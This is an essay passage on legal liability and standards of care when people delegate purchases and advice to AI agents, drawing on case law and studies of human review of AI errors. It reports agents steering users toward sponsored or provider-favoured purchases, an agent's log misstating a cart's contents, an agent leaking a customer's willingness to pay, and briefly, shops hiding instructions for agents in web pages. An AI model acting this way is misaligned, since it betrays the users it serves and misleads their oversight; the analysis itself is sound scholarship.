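An agent's skill does not protect the user if the agent favours someone else. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) imagine a user who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it for $425 and for $450, and buys it for $450 because the agent's provider has a deal with that seller. The purchase is within budget, and the user never learns about the cheaper offer. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty.

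Models will do something similar if the company that runs them asks. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues, described in *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), models were gently instructed to favour a sponsored flight that cost roughly twice as much as the alternative, and most of the 23 recommended it. On the mock shopping website, by contrast, models had penalised products with a "sponsored" tag. They may discount other companies' advertisements but still follow the company that operates them. *Just Ask for a Table* found that a user could defeat the sponsored recommendations in twelve models with a prompt of about thirty tokens, or some twenty words. Few users would know to try this, but a provider could build the same safeguard in for everyone.

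It may have little reason to. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) notes that OpenAI extended advertising in ChatGPT to 31 European markets in August 2026. Advertising gives the provider customers other than the user, even if the advertisement beside an answer doesn't affect it.

Lawyers, doctors and investment advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty, so they must put the client's interests ahead of their own. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, would extend this duty to assistants that present themselves as advisers. These assistants would have to disclose conflicts of interest, and sometimes decline to answer because of them, and could not use what people tell them in ways that harm those people. One objection is that an assistant is a tool and can no more owe loyalty than a hammer can. Erickson replies that the duty would bind the company, and that a product designed to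 feel like a trusted adviser is not much like a hammer. As Erickson accepts, fiduciaries can still make honest mistakes, so a standard of skill would be needed as well as a duty of loyalty.

An assistant may need more than good intentions to keep a user's secrets. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) gave a language model a description of a customer and had it shop on the customer's behalf. From the conversation alone, a seller could infer almost exactly how much the customer was willing to pay. The agent leaked this because it followed the description faithfully, so better instructions would not stop the leak. Alavi and Nozari propose changing the architecture instead.

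Rory Van Loo, in *Consumer Agents*, traces the absence of such duties in American consumer law to the Depression, when lawmakers strengthened labour unions for workers and placed heightened duties on advisers to investors, but for consumers only regulated sellers. Van Loo wants the law to ensure first that helpful agents can operate, since Amazon and other companies have tried to keep them off their sites. It should then ensure that the agents are loyal, in some cases through a fiduciary duty, because people may trust an agent too much or be unable to judge its work.

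The European Law Institute's rules are milder. Article 12 makes providers disclose potential conflicts of interest, while Busch suggests that the EU may need a duty of "loyalty by design". Disclosure alone looks like a weak remedy for people who use an agent so that they don't have to read. The model rules are not binding, but *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants* describes a follow-up project, due to run until March 2027, that will turn some of this into standard contract terms.

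### When laypeople may borrow an expert's competence

American tax law already lets people rely on someone else's competence, but it treats advisers and software differently. In *United States v. Boyle* (1985), an executor left an estate's tax return to his lawyer, who filed it three months late. The Supreme Court upheld the penalty because it takes no expertise to know that returns have a deadline. But the Court said taxpayers can reasonably rely on an adviser's answer to a question of tax law, because most of them cannot spot a mistake in it and making them seek a second opinion would "nullify the very purpose of seeking the advice of a presumed expert".

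The US Tax Court set out the conditions in *Neonatology Associates v. Commissioner* (2000). The adviser must be a competent professional with enough expertise to justify the reliance. The taxpayer must give the adviser the necessary and accurate information and actually rely on the advice in good faith. The doctors in that case had claimed deductions for a life insurance scheme on the advice of an insurance salesman who was not a tax professional, and they had to pay the penalty.

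Taxpayers who blame their software usually lose. In *Bunney v. Commissioner* (2000), the Tax Court reasoned that a tax program is only as good as the information entered into it. In *Olsen v. Commissioner* (2011), the court excused a man who had made one mistake while copying figures from an unfamiliar form into interview-based tax software. It did so because he had been careful and the mistake was honest, without treating the program as his adviser.

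People ask an AI assistant the kinds of questions they would ask a tax adviser. Someone who asks whether a payment counts as taxable income cannot check the assistant's answer any more than they could check an accountant's. The reasoning in *Bunney* fits this case badly, because the user has supplied accurate facts and the answer is wrong. In other respects, the assistant is more like tax software. Federal regulations define tax advice as the analysis or conclusion of a "person" other than the taxpayer. An accountant can also face penalties, a negligence claim and the loss of a licence, so someone can still be held responsible when the law excuses the client.

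A general-purpose assistant whose provider disclaims all accuracy may most resemble the insurance salesman, who sounded knowledgeable but had no relevant qualification. It would look more like an adviser if its provider had met a standard of skill and accepted liability for bad advice. The tax cases therefore support relying on someone else's competence only when someone vouches for it. Under *Boyle*, users also remain responsible for simple things they could have handled without an expert.

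### Whose knowledge counts when programs make a contract

If a court assesses the agent's reading, it may also have to decide whether Ana knew what her agent had processed. The law generally treats a client as knowing what her human agent learned while working for her. The leading case on software is *Quoine v B2C2*, which the Singapore Court of Appeal decided in 2020.

B2C2 traded on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange with a program that set prices automatically. The programmer had included a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for when the program could not get enough market data. In April 2017, a failure in Quoine's systems cut the supply of ordinary orders. The exchange's software then began closing other customers' positions, buying ether for them from B2C2 at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued.

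Quoine argued that the buyers had made a mistake and that B2C2 could not hold them to the trades. Nobody at B2C2 had known about the trades as they happened, so the majority looked at what the programmer had known from the time he wrote the program until the trades. It asked whether he had realised that a trade at the fallback price could only result from a mistake, and had meant to profit from that. It found that he had not, and B2C2 won. Lord Mance dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he believed such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

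The majority's reasoning depended on the programs being deterministic, meaning they always respond to the same input in the same way. The programmer's knowledge then explains what the program does. It explains much less about what an agent built on a language model does, since no programmer at Ana's provider ever thought about her fare. If the airline had mistakenly offered her a 300-euro ticket for 3 euros, a test based on the programmer's knowledge would probably let her keep it, while Lord Mance's test might not.

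Lord Mance's approach seems to fit agents better, because it doesn't require a human mind behind each purchase. But it concerns a party who wants to profit from somebody else's obvious error. It doesn't follow that a court should treat Ana as knowing every line her agent processed. That would bind her to the small print more firmly than if she had skimmed the page herself.

### People with a poor assistant, or none

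A standard based on assistants' competence could disadvantage everyone who lacks a good assistant. Busch cites a McKinsey survey in which 63% of EU consumers used AI tools to compare offers. If courts treated those buyers as the average consumer, the other 37% would have to cope with terms that traders had written for machines. The law professor Lauren Willis told Bloomberg Law that making consumers acquire technology to fight businesses' technology is no real solution, and that businesses would win such a contest.

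Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) gives an idea of how much a weaker assistant can cost the person relying on it. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees had Claude agents trade belongings for them in an office market, without having to approve the deals. In two of the four runs, the company secretly assigned each person at random, with equal odds, to either Claude Opus 4.5, its best model at the time, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. On average, Opus agents sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku agents did and bought it for $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. A broken bicycle sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku.

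The participants did not notice the disadvantage of having a weaker model. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair, they rated Opus deals at 4.05 and Haiku deals at 4.06. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference, so careful instructions did not make up for a weaker model. The study was a pilot with volunteers from a single company, but it undermines the reply that people with a poor assistant can switch to a better one, because they would first have to realise that theirs is poor.

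A court could avoid the problem by judging each buyer by the assistant she actually had, but a trader cannot know which agent will visit its page. It seems better to set separate benchmarks for traders and providers. Traders should keep writing for an average consumer who reads without help, and they should not manipulate software. Providers should meet a minimum standard of skill that is no lower for a cheap or free model, just as the court expected Mrs Weston, a learner, to drive like a qualified driver.

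Some providers might withdraw free AI agents rather than meet that minimum, but they could instead promise less. An assistant that finds flights and leaves payment to the user would not have to meet the standard for one that buys them.

### Ana's booking by the agent's standard

If traders may presume that a buyer has an assistant, Ana's complaint against the airline fails even more clearly, and would fail even if the line about refunds had been too small for a person to read. Her claim against the provider is strong under the agent's standard. Shopping agents could already follow simple instructions almost without error in 2025, so one that bought a non-refundable ticket after she had asked for a refundable one fell below any reasonable standard of skill. Yao's standard would also have required the agent to ask her first, because it counts irreversible actions as high-risk and she could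 not get her money back. If the agent picked that fare because the airline was paying the provider, the provider was also disloyal. The confirmation email still weakens her claim because, like the filing deadline in *Boyle*, the word "non-refundable" takes no expertise to understand.

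## Can people catch an assistant's mistakes?

The main criticism of Ana is that she left one email unread. This is fair only if someone who opened the email would have noticed the word "non-refundable" and realised that the agent had bought the wrong ticket. If checking would have made no difference, as with the hazard lights in *Haines v Talbott*, her failure to check should not reduce her damages. The stricter view of delegation therefore depends on users being able to find mistakes when they try, while the protective view assumes that many cannot. Researchers have tested both assumptions, mostly on doctors.

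A useful measure is the catch rate, the share of an assistant's errors that a reviewer notices and corrects. Reviewers can miss an error because they don't look, because they look but don't know enough to see it, or because they drop a right answer when the assistant disagrees. The reason matters for the standard of care because someone who didn't look may have been careless, but it is hard to say that of someone who read the output attentively and lacked the knowledge to question it.

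### Not looking

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and were free to ignore it. Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

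The first experiment tested 359 people in a laboratory. Those without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those who had it solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They opened the chat for a little over half of the puzzles, and when they opened it and got a wrong answer, they followed it 79.8% of the time. Access to the chatbot also raised confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, although about half of its answers were wrong.

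Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an answer with little scrutiny. Their third experiment, with 450 people online, suggests that many could have done better. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they were right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others, so even with a reason to check, they followed it more than half the time. People don't become much better at arithmetic in a few minutes, so extra effort probably explains much of the difference. The experiment combined money with feedback, so it cannot show which of them helped.

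In the second experiment, a 30-second time limit made people less accurate overall, but they followed the assistant's wrong answers about as often (72.3%) as people without a limit did (74.6%).

These puzzles are an unusual test, because the chatbot gave a wrong answer that many people would have thought of anyway. Someone who asked for a refundable ticket isn't similarly inclined to accept a non-refundable one. On the other hand, a chatbot that is wrong half the time should make people suspicious sooner than one that is nearly always right.

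Outside the laboratory, people often choose not to check an assistant's work. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an interview study, found that people adjusted how much they checked to the apparent stakes, the time they had, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. Some knowingly let the AI work unsupervised. Others realised only afterwards that they had stopped paying attention, and participants described skimming summaries and approving commands without examining them. A court could reasonably accept a deliberate decision not to check a cheap purchase, but reject the same decision about a dose of medicine. Unnoticed lapses are harder to influence with a legal rule, because people can't weigh a risk they don't realise they are taking.

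Professionals also miss errors in routine work. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care doctors handled 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to deal with them adequately, which puts the catch rate at roughly 25% to 35%. The result does not show whether the doctors skimmed the drafts or read and trusted them. Lack of knowledge seems the least likely explanation, because primary care doctors answer such messages every day.

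### Looking without seeing the error

The people in the research most like Ana are twelve employees of a large technology company who tried Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. It displays its plan, a description of each action and screenshots of the pages it visits. For *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked them to run three tasks at the same time: add a particular pizza to an online cart, collect every tuna appetiser from a recipe site, and work out how much a family of four would save by buying annual aquarium passes.

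The person and the agent together got the pizza order wrong in one of nine attempts, the recipes in five of ten and the aquarium passes in ten of twelve, excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults. The participant with the wrong pizza order had read and believed the agent's log, which showed three items in the cart when there were only two. Ana would have the same problem if an approval screen displayed the agent's summary of the fare instead of the airline's own wording.

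Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then designed a display that listed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. Twelve people found errors faster with it, but they were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had approached the task reasonably. The groups were too small for the exact rates to be reliable. The study is better evidence that people go wrong by checking the agent's account of its work, because checking the work itself takes too long.

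People are much better at catching errors they can see in the text. *For the record*, a review of software that turns speech into medical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in such notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A reviewer who knows what the patient said can recognise a wrong word on the page, but omissions are harder to spot because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing.

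People who know the subject are better at catching an assistant's mistakes. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that junior trainees and doctors outside their specialty agree with wrong AI output more often, and that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify. Across Shaw and Nave's experiments, participants who did well on a short reasoning test were less easily misled. A legal standard cannot give people that ability, so it can only require them to consult a source they can understand. The man with the medicine could have done this if the packet stated the maximum dose.

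### Giving up the right answer

Psychologists described automation bias, the tendency to defer too readily to automated advice, in aviation long before chatbots, and later studies found it in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports an earlier study of 27 radiologists who read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The least experienced rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The most experienced were therefore more than twice as accurate as the least experienced when the suggestion was wrong, but they still misrated over half of those mammograms. Because these figures compare readings with right and wrong suggestions, they don't separate errors caused by deference from errors the radiologists would have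 made on their own.

A newer study separates the two groups by recording the doctors' own answers first. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 doctors working in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. After answering alone, the doctors saw an answer from CORA, an assistant that searches and cites medical texts. They judged whether the citations supported CORA's answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

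In 48 of the 736 decisions, the doctor's first answer was right and CORA's was wrong. The doctors gave up their correct answer in 17 of these cases, or about one in three. Citations seem to have strongly influenced whether they switched. Doctors switched to the wrong answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought at least one citation supported it, but in only 2 of the 25 where they saw no support. The numbers are small, and nobody assigned the supportive citations at random, so doctors who were already wavering may have read the sources more generously. Some of the correct first answers may also have been guesses that a doctor was sensible to drop.

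Doctors in this study who saw CORA's answer corrected 110 of their mistakes and turned 23 correct answers into wrong ones, so changing their minds was usually the right thing to do. A court that treated every change of mind as weakness would discourage the corrections along with the mistakes. It would be fairer to ask whether the doctor had a specific reason to doubt the assistant, such as a cited source that did not match the answer.

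Explanations from an AI do not reliably help people catch its mistakes. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study in which systematically biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. In another study it covers, explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis even though the explanations contained errors.

People may defer to AI assistants less often in ordinary practice than in experiments that plant errors. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real clinics, where some doctors received material that a chatbot had prepared before the consultation. If those doctors had copied the material, their clinical notes should have differed from those of doctors without a chatbot, but a statistical classifier could not tell the two sets apart. This is good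 evidence against wholesale copying, but it does not show how often the doctors caught the chatbot's mistakes.

### Training and warnings

Employers and regulators can order training more easily than any other remedy. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on how language models work and how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

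Doctors who received some recommendations with planted errors averaged 73.3% on a score for diagnostic reasoning, while the others averaged 84.9%. They put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Only half of that group's recommendations contained planted errors, so the loss in those cases was probably much larger than the average loss.

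The trial had no group of untrained doctors, so it cannot show whether the course helped. But it found that doctors can still follow bad advice after such a course, and an employer could not assume that a day or two of instruction makes staff reliable reviewers.

None of these experiments tested a warning on its own. Shaw and Nave came closest by telling people immediately when they got a puzzle wrong, but they combined this feedback with a reward. In their study, people who trusted AI less also followed its wrong answers less often, so a warning that lowered trust might help people catch more mistakes. It might equally lead them to reject good answers.

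Many programmers are already suspicious of AI output in general. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) cites a survey of developers in which 46% distrusted AI output and 33% trusted it, although 84% used AI tools or planned to. That survey measured attitudes, and a programmer who distrusts AI code in general still has to find the faulty line. The case for giving specific warnings more weight than general ones therefore rests mainly on common sense.

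### Whether using AI wears skill away

A reviewer could also catch a smaller share of mistakes over the years if she stops practising. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology) is the study people usually cite for this. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for growths, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. Software can now mark possible growths on the screen. If it misses one, only the doctor can find it, so catching the software's omissions depends partly on the doctor's skill without AI.

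Four Polish centres introduced such software in late 2021 and then used it on randomly scheduled days. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the software arrived. Nineteen experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. The drop is unlikely to be due to chance, and it remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

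The schedule randomly assigned examinations to use AI or not, but every doctor worked in a centre that had AI, and the study had no comparison centres without it. Anything else that changed that winter could therefore have contributed. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that this extra work might be responsible.

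Some of the detailed results are also reasons for caution. With the software on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, below the earlier rate without it. That fits Osmani's explanation, although Budzyń and colleagues take it as a sign that earlier trials had exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors AI had already made worse. The fall was 15.1 percentage points among the five female doctors and 2.9 points among the fourteen men, and the men's figure could be due to chance. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

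Even if AI caused the fall, the study cannot show whether doctors lost skill or paid less attention. A doctor who works with the software on Tuesday may look less carefully on Wednesday, but recover within a week of losing access to it.

In a later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The doctors found at least one growth of five millimetres or more in 29.7% of examinations before AI and 30.0% after its removal. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. Or the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have relied much on the software, since it did not improve their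 results while they had it. The trial could have missed a modest loss of skill because it left out growths under five millimetres and some of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase.

Okumura and colleagues (2025) studied an arrangement closer to the Polish one in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*. One hospital put the software in half of its examination rooms for three years, and the researchers compared 4,712 matched patients. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. However, doctors may have improved with practice during that time, which could hide some loss of skill.

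On this evidence, a court should be slow to assume that years of using AI have made a professional less able to check its output. An employer has more reason to act, because it can periodically measure how well staff work without AI.

### How many errors survive

The number of people harmed depends on both how many errors the assistant makes and what share of them reviewers catch. If an assistant gets a share *e* of its answers wrong and the reviewer catches a share *c* of those errors, the share of answers still wrong after review is *e* × (1 − *c*).

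Suppose an older assistant is wrong 2% of the time and an attentive reviewer catches half of its errors. In 10,000 answers there are 200 errors, of which 100 remain after review, or 1% of answers. Suppose a newer assistant is wrong 0.5% of the time and a bored reviewer catches only 10% of its errors. That makes 50 errors, of which 45 remain, or 0.45%. The people who depend on the newer assistant are better off, even though its reviewer misses most of the errors. They would be better off even with no review, because 0.5% of the answers they receive would be wrong instead of 1%.

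This is awkward for a standard of care that focuses on the reviewer. The bored reviewer is plainly more careless than her colleague, yet a patient should choose her and her assistant over the other pair. She could still do better. Raising her catch rate from 10% to 50% would leave 25 errors instead of 45, preventing 20. But that increase would prevent 80 errors with the older assistant, so the same attention prevents fewer errors as assistants improve.

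Checking also becomes harder to sustain as an assistant improves. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where mistakes are costly, points out that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets, so each improvement in accuracy can make the remaining errors harder to find. It also cites work by Bastani and Cachon showing that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as AI becomes more accurate. A falling catch rate may therefore be a predictable effect of a better assistant, and poor evidence that the reviewer has become a worse employee.

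A modest improvement in an assistant's accuracy can leave more errors uncaught if it leads people to check less carefully. If an assistant errs in 2% of 10,000 answers and its reviewer catches half of those errors, 100 remain. If the error rate fell to 1.2% but the reviewer relaxed and caught only 10% of the errors, 108 would remain. If the error rate fell to 0.5%, at most 50 would remain, even if she caught none.

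Some real systems already have error rates in this range. In a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists examined lung tissue with and without AI. The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, or 2.3%. In 12 of those, or 0.2% of all readings, the result met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. The pathologists did not necessarily catch the other 108 errors, since they may have got some of those cases wrong even without the AI.

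### What the calculation leaves out

The formula subtracts the errors that a reviewer catches but leaves out the ones she adds. Chanda and colleagues published enough detail to count both. CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and the doctors ended up with the right answer in 31 of those, a catch rate of 34%. By the formula, 61 errors should have remained. But the doctors also ended up wrong in 67 decisions where CORA had been right, mostly because they kept their own mistaken answer, which brought the total to 128 errors. CORA alone would have been right in 87.5% of the decisions, compared with 82.6% for the doctors who had its help.

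*AI Consilium* summarises two other trials with similar results. In a randomised trial of treatment decisions, doctors with GPT-4 did not automatically outperform GPT-4 alone, and a 2026 trial had a similar result for diagnosis. Written cases and multiple-choice questions favour software, since nobody has to examine a patient or find out what she forgot to mention. Still, adding a human reviewer doesn't guarantee fewer errors, and a rule that assumes it does could make things worse.

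Review also takes time, which the formula does not count. *For the record* reports that clinicians in a simulation needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. Whether editing is worth that time depends on how many errors it removes and how much harm those errors would do.

The most serious omission is that the formula gives every error the same weight. Suppose the older assistant's 100 surviving errors cost €50 each, or €5,000 in total. Of the newer assistant's 45, 44 also cost €50 each, but one leads to an unnecessary operation that costs €20,000, bringing the total to €22,200. The newer pair makes fewer than half as many mistakes but causes more than four times the loss. Such a case can be easy to miss in an average error rate measured over thousands of ordinary questions, because it may occur only once.

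Reviewers can partly make up for this by checking more carefully when more is at stake, as the people in *Looks Fine to Me* said they did. But they were judging by how high the stakes seemed beforehand. Most people would be inclined to check a medicine dose because the request looks dangerous from the start, whereas Ana's booking would have looked like a routine purchase within her budget until she had to cancel.

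## Who can prevent the loss most cheaply, and what liability makes people do

Reading one confirmation email takes about a minute, but reading one for every purchase an agent makes takes much longer, and most of that time is wasted if the agent rarely makes mistakes. Whether Ana was careless therefore depends on both how long checking takes and how many mistakes it catches. American lawyers weigh the two using a test that Learned Hand devised in a case about a sunken barge, fifteen years after he held the tug owners liable for having no radios.

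### A barge without its attendant

In January 1944 the *Anna C*, a barge carrying flour, was moored at a pier in New York harbour. Her attendant, the bargee, had gone ashore the previous evening. Men from a tug adjusted the lines that held her and five other barges, then cast off another line that was in the tug's way. The six barges drifted away, and the *Anna C* hit a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole in her hull. Two tugs with pumps could have kept her afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak, and she sank.

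The barge's owner claimed its losses from the companies behind the tug, which replied that the bargee should have been on board. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Hand reasoned that an owner who omits a precaution is careless if the burden of taking it (*B*) is less than the probability that the barge will break loose (*P*) multiplied by the injury that will result if it does (*L*). He developed the test for barges that damage other vessels, but he thought that an owner who would be liable for such damage must also accept lower damages when its own barge is harmed. The test therefore covers both the homeowner who cracks her neighbour's ceiling and the man who makes himself ill.

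The court divided the owner's loss according to what the bargee could have prevented. The tug's men would have ignored him if he had tried to stop the barges drifting off, so the owner recovered the cost of the collision in full. But he could have called for help before the barge sank, so the owner had to bear a third of the damage from the sinking. Similarly, reading her email could not have stopped the purchase, but it might have let Ana cancel. Hand wrote that the barge "must not be the bargee's prison" and held only that somebody should have been on board during daylight working hours, in a harbour busy with wartime traffic.

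Few precautions remove a risk completely, so a precaution's cost has to be compared with the expected loss it prevents. If a reviewer catches a share *c* of an assistant's errors, her check is worth making when its cost, *B*, is less than *c* × *P* × *L*. Catch rates in the experiments were low, and a check that rarely finds an error is worth making only if it costs little relative to the expected loss.

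### The cheapest cost avoider

A court applies Hand's test to each party separately, so it may find several of them careless, or none. The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi would instead put a loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who can prevent such accidents at the lowest cost, to give that party a reason to prevent them.

In a 1972 article, Calabresi and Hirschoff argued that their strict liability test was better than Hand's test. Under Hand's test, a judge has to decide whether a precaution was worth its cost, while under theirs the judge only has to decide who was in the best position to make that judgment and act on it. That party pays even if it did nothing wrong. Their test is attractive for cases involving AI agents because a judge can hardly work out what a more accurate model would have cost to build.

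The cheapest avoider depends on the mistake. If Ana had forgotten to say that she wanted a refundable ticket, she could have prevented the loss by typing one more word. If the agent misread the fare page, the provider could have prevented the loss by fixing the software once for all its users. If a shop hid instructions to the agent in its page, the shop could have prevented the loss by leaving them out. Terms like Citi's put both of the first two losses on the customer, although she can do very little about the agent's misreading.

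When two parties can each reduce the risk, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that exempting one of them from liability will lead that party to do too little. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) would also consider who has the resources to remedy the harm. A large provider is usually better able than its users both to prevent harm and to remedy it, though a small start-up may be able to prevent a loss that it could never pay for.

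### An invented example

The following figures are invented. An agent makes a mistake in 1% of purchases, and each mistake loses the full price of 400 euros, so the expected loss is 4 euros per purchase. Checking a purchase before it becomes final takes the user time worth 2 euros. A novice catches 10% of the mistakes, an average user 30% and an expert 60%.

| User | Share of mistakes caught | Saving from a check at €400 | Saving from a check at €4,000 | Price above which a €2 check pays |
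|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 10% | €0.40 | €4 | €2,000 |
| Average user | 30% | €1.20 | €12 | €667 |
| Expert | 60% | €2.40 | €24 | €333 |

When 400 euros are at stake, only the expert should check, because only her check saves more than the 2 euros it costs. All three should check when 4,000 euros are at stake.

Suppose the provider can cut the error rate from 1% to 0.4% by spending 50 cents per purchase. On a 400-euro purchase, this prevents 2.40 euros of expected loss, as much as the expert's check does, for a quarter of the cost. Her check is then no longer worthwhile, because it would save only 96 cents of the remaining 1.60 euros of expected loss. Over a million such purchases, the provider would spend 500,000 euros to prevent 2.4 million euros in losses. On a 4,000-euro purchase, the expected loss would still be 16 euros after the improvement. The average user and the expert should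 then keep checking, but the novice should stop, because checking would save only 1.60 euros.

### How the benchmark person decides who is negligent

Suppose Ana is a novice who did not check a 400-euro booking, and the provider made no improvement. A court that uses the expert as its benchmark would find Ana negligent, because an expert's check is worth more than it costs, but a court that uses the average user would not. For any booking priced between 333 and 2,000 euros, at least one of the three benchmark persons would check and at least one would not, so the choice of benchmark largely determines the result.

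The expert benchmark also gives novices poor incentives. If the provider must compensate Ana for the agent's mistakes, but the court cuts her damages by a quarter when she did not check, skipping the check costs her 1 euro per purchase on average. A check costs 2 euros, so she will keep skipping it and lose that euro. If the court cuts her damages by three quarters, skipping costs her 3 euros, so she will spend 2 euros on a check each time to prevent 40 cents of loss. An average-user benchmark has the same fault to a lesser degree. At 1,000 euros it requires a check that saves the average user 3 euros but the novice only 1. Courts have reason to accept this, since a standard that varied with each user's ability would bring back the problem Chief Justice Tindal saw in the standard Menlove proposed.

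Even the novice should check when 4,000 euros is at stake, but an average user who checks still misses 70% of mistakes. A court could therefore find Ana careless but not reduce her damages, as with the hazard lights in *Haines v Talbott*, because checking might not have prevented the loss. However, the 70% figure is an average over many kinds of mistake, so a court should first consider how easy the particular mistake was to spot.

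Hand had no figures to put into his formula in the barge case, and courts rarely have them in other cases, but they may have more in cases about AI. *Operational Agency* (2026), which applies the formula to safety measures such as content filters and human oversight, suggests that an AI system's own risk assessments could serve as evidence of the probabilities and losses. Providers also have far more data about their agents' mistakes than any one user does, which is another reason to expect more of providers.

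### How much of the loss a provider has to bear

Whether the provider makes the 50-cent improvement depends on who pays for mistakes. If users bear all the losses, the provider gains only if customers notice and prefer its more accurate agent. In Anthropic's office market, people with the weaker agent did not notice their disadvantage. If the provider bears every loss, it saves 2.40 euros for each 50 cents it spends.

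Between these extremes, the improvement pays for itself once the provider bears about 21% of the losses. A provider that expects to pay a third of them would save 80 cents per purchase, so it would make the improvement. But it would refuse an improvement that cost 1 euro and prevented the same losses, even though the public would be 1.40 euros better off per purchase. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) use an economic model of agents that work inside users' accounts and also conclude that a provider invests too little in safety when other people bear part of the harm.

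If the provider must pay for every loss, a user who is sure of a full refund has no reason to check a 4,000-euro purchase, even though checking would be worthwhile. Moderately reducing her compensation for contributory negligence gives her a reason to check. The reduction should apply only to purchases large enough to justify a check by an ordinary user, or to mistakes she could see at a glance.

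### What mock jurors think of doctors who overrule AI

These calculations assume that people facing liability will take the precautions worth taking, and experiments give this some support. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments with mostly wrong AI advice. People rewarded for accuracy relied on the AI less and overrode it more often. Shaw and Nave found a similar effect when they combined money with feedback.

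A doctor who might face a malpractice suit has a different incentive. She pays only if a patient is harmed and a court finds her decision unreasonable, so it helps her to choose what a court will approve. Researchers have studied what a court might approve by giving invented cases to mock jurors, who read the facts and decide as if they sat on a jury.

In the earliest of these experiments, from March 2020, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*) recruited 2,000 American adults and analysed the answers of about two thirds. Participants read about an AI system that advised a doctor to give a woman with ovarian cancer either the standard chemotherapy dose of 900 milligrams or an unusual dose of 4,500. The doctor either followed the advice or gave the other dose, and the treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants then rated, from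 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

Doctors who followed AI advice to give the standard dose scored 5.77, while those who rejected it scored 3.87. When the AI recommended five times the normal dose, doctors who followed it scored 5.09, and those who kept to standard care scored 4.55. The participants thus judged doctors slightly more favorably for following the unorthodox advice, although legal scholars had expected the law to punish doctors for doing so.

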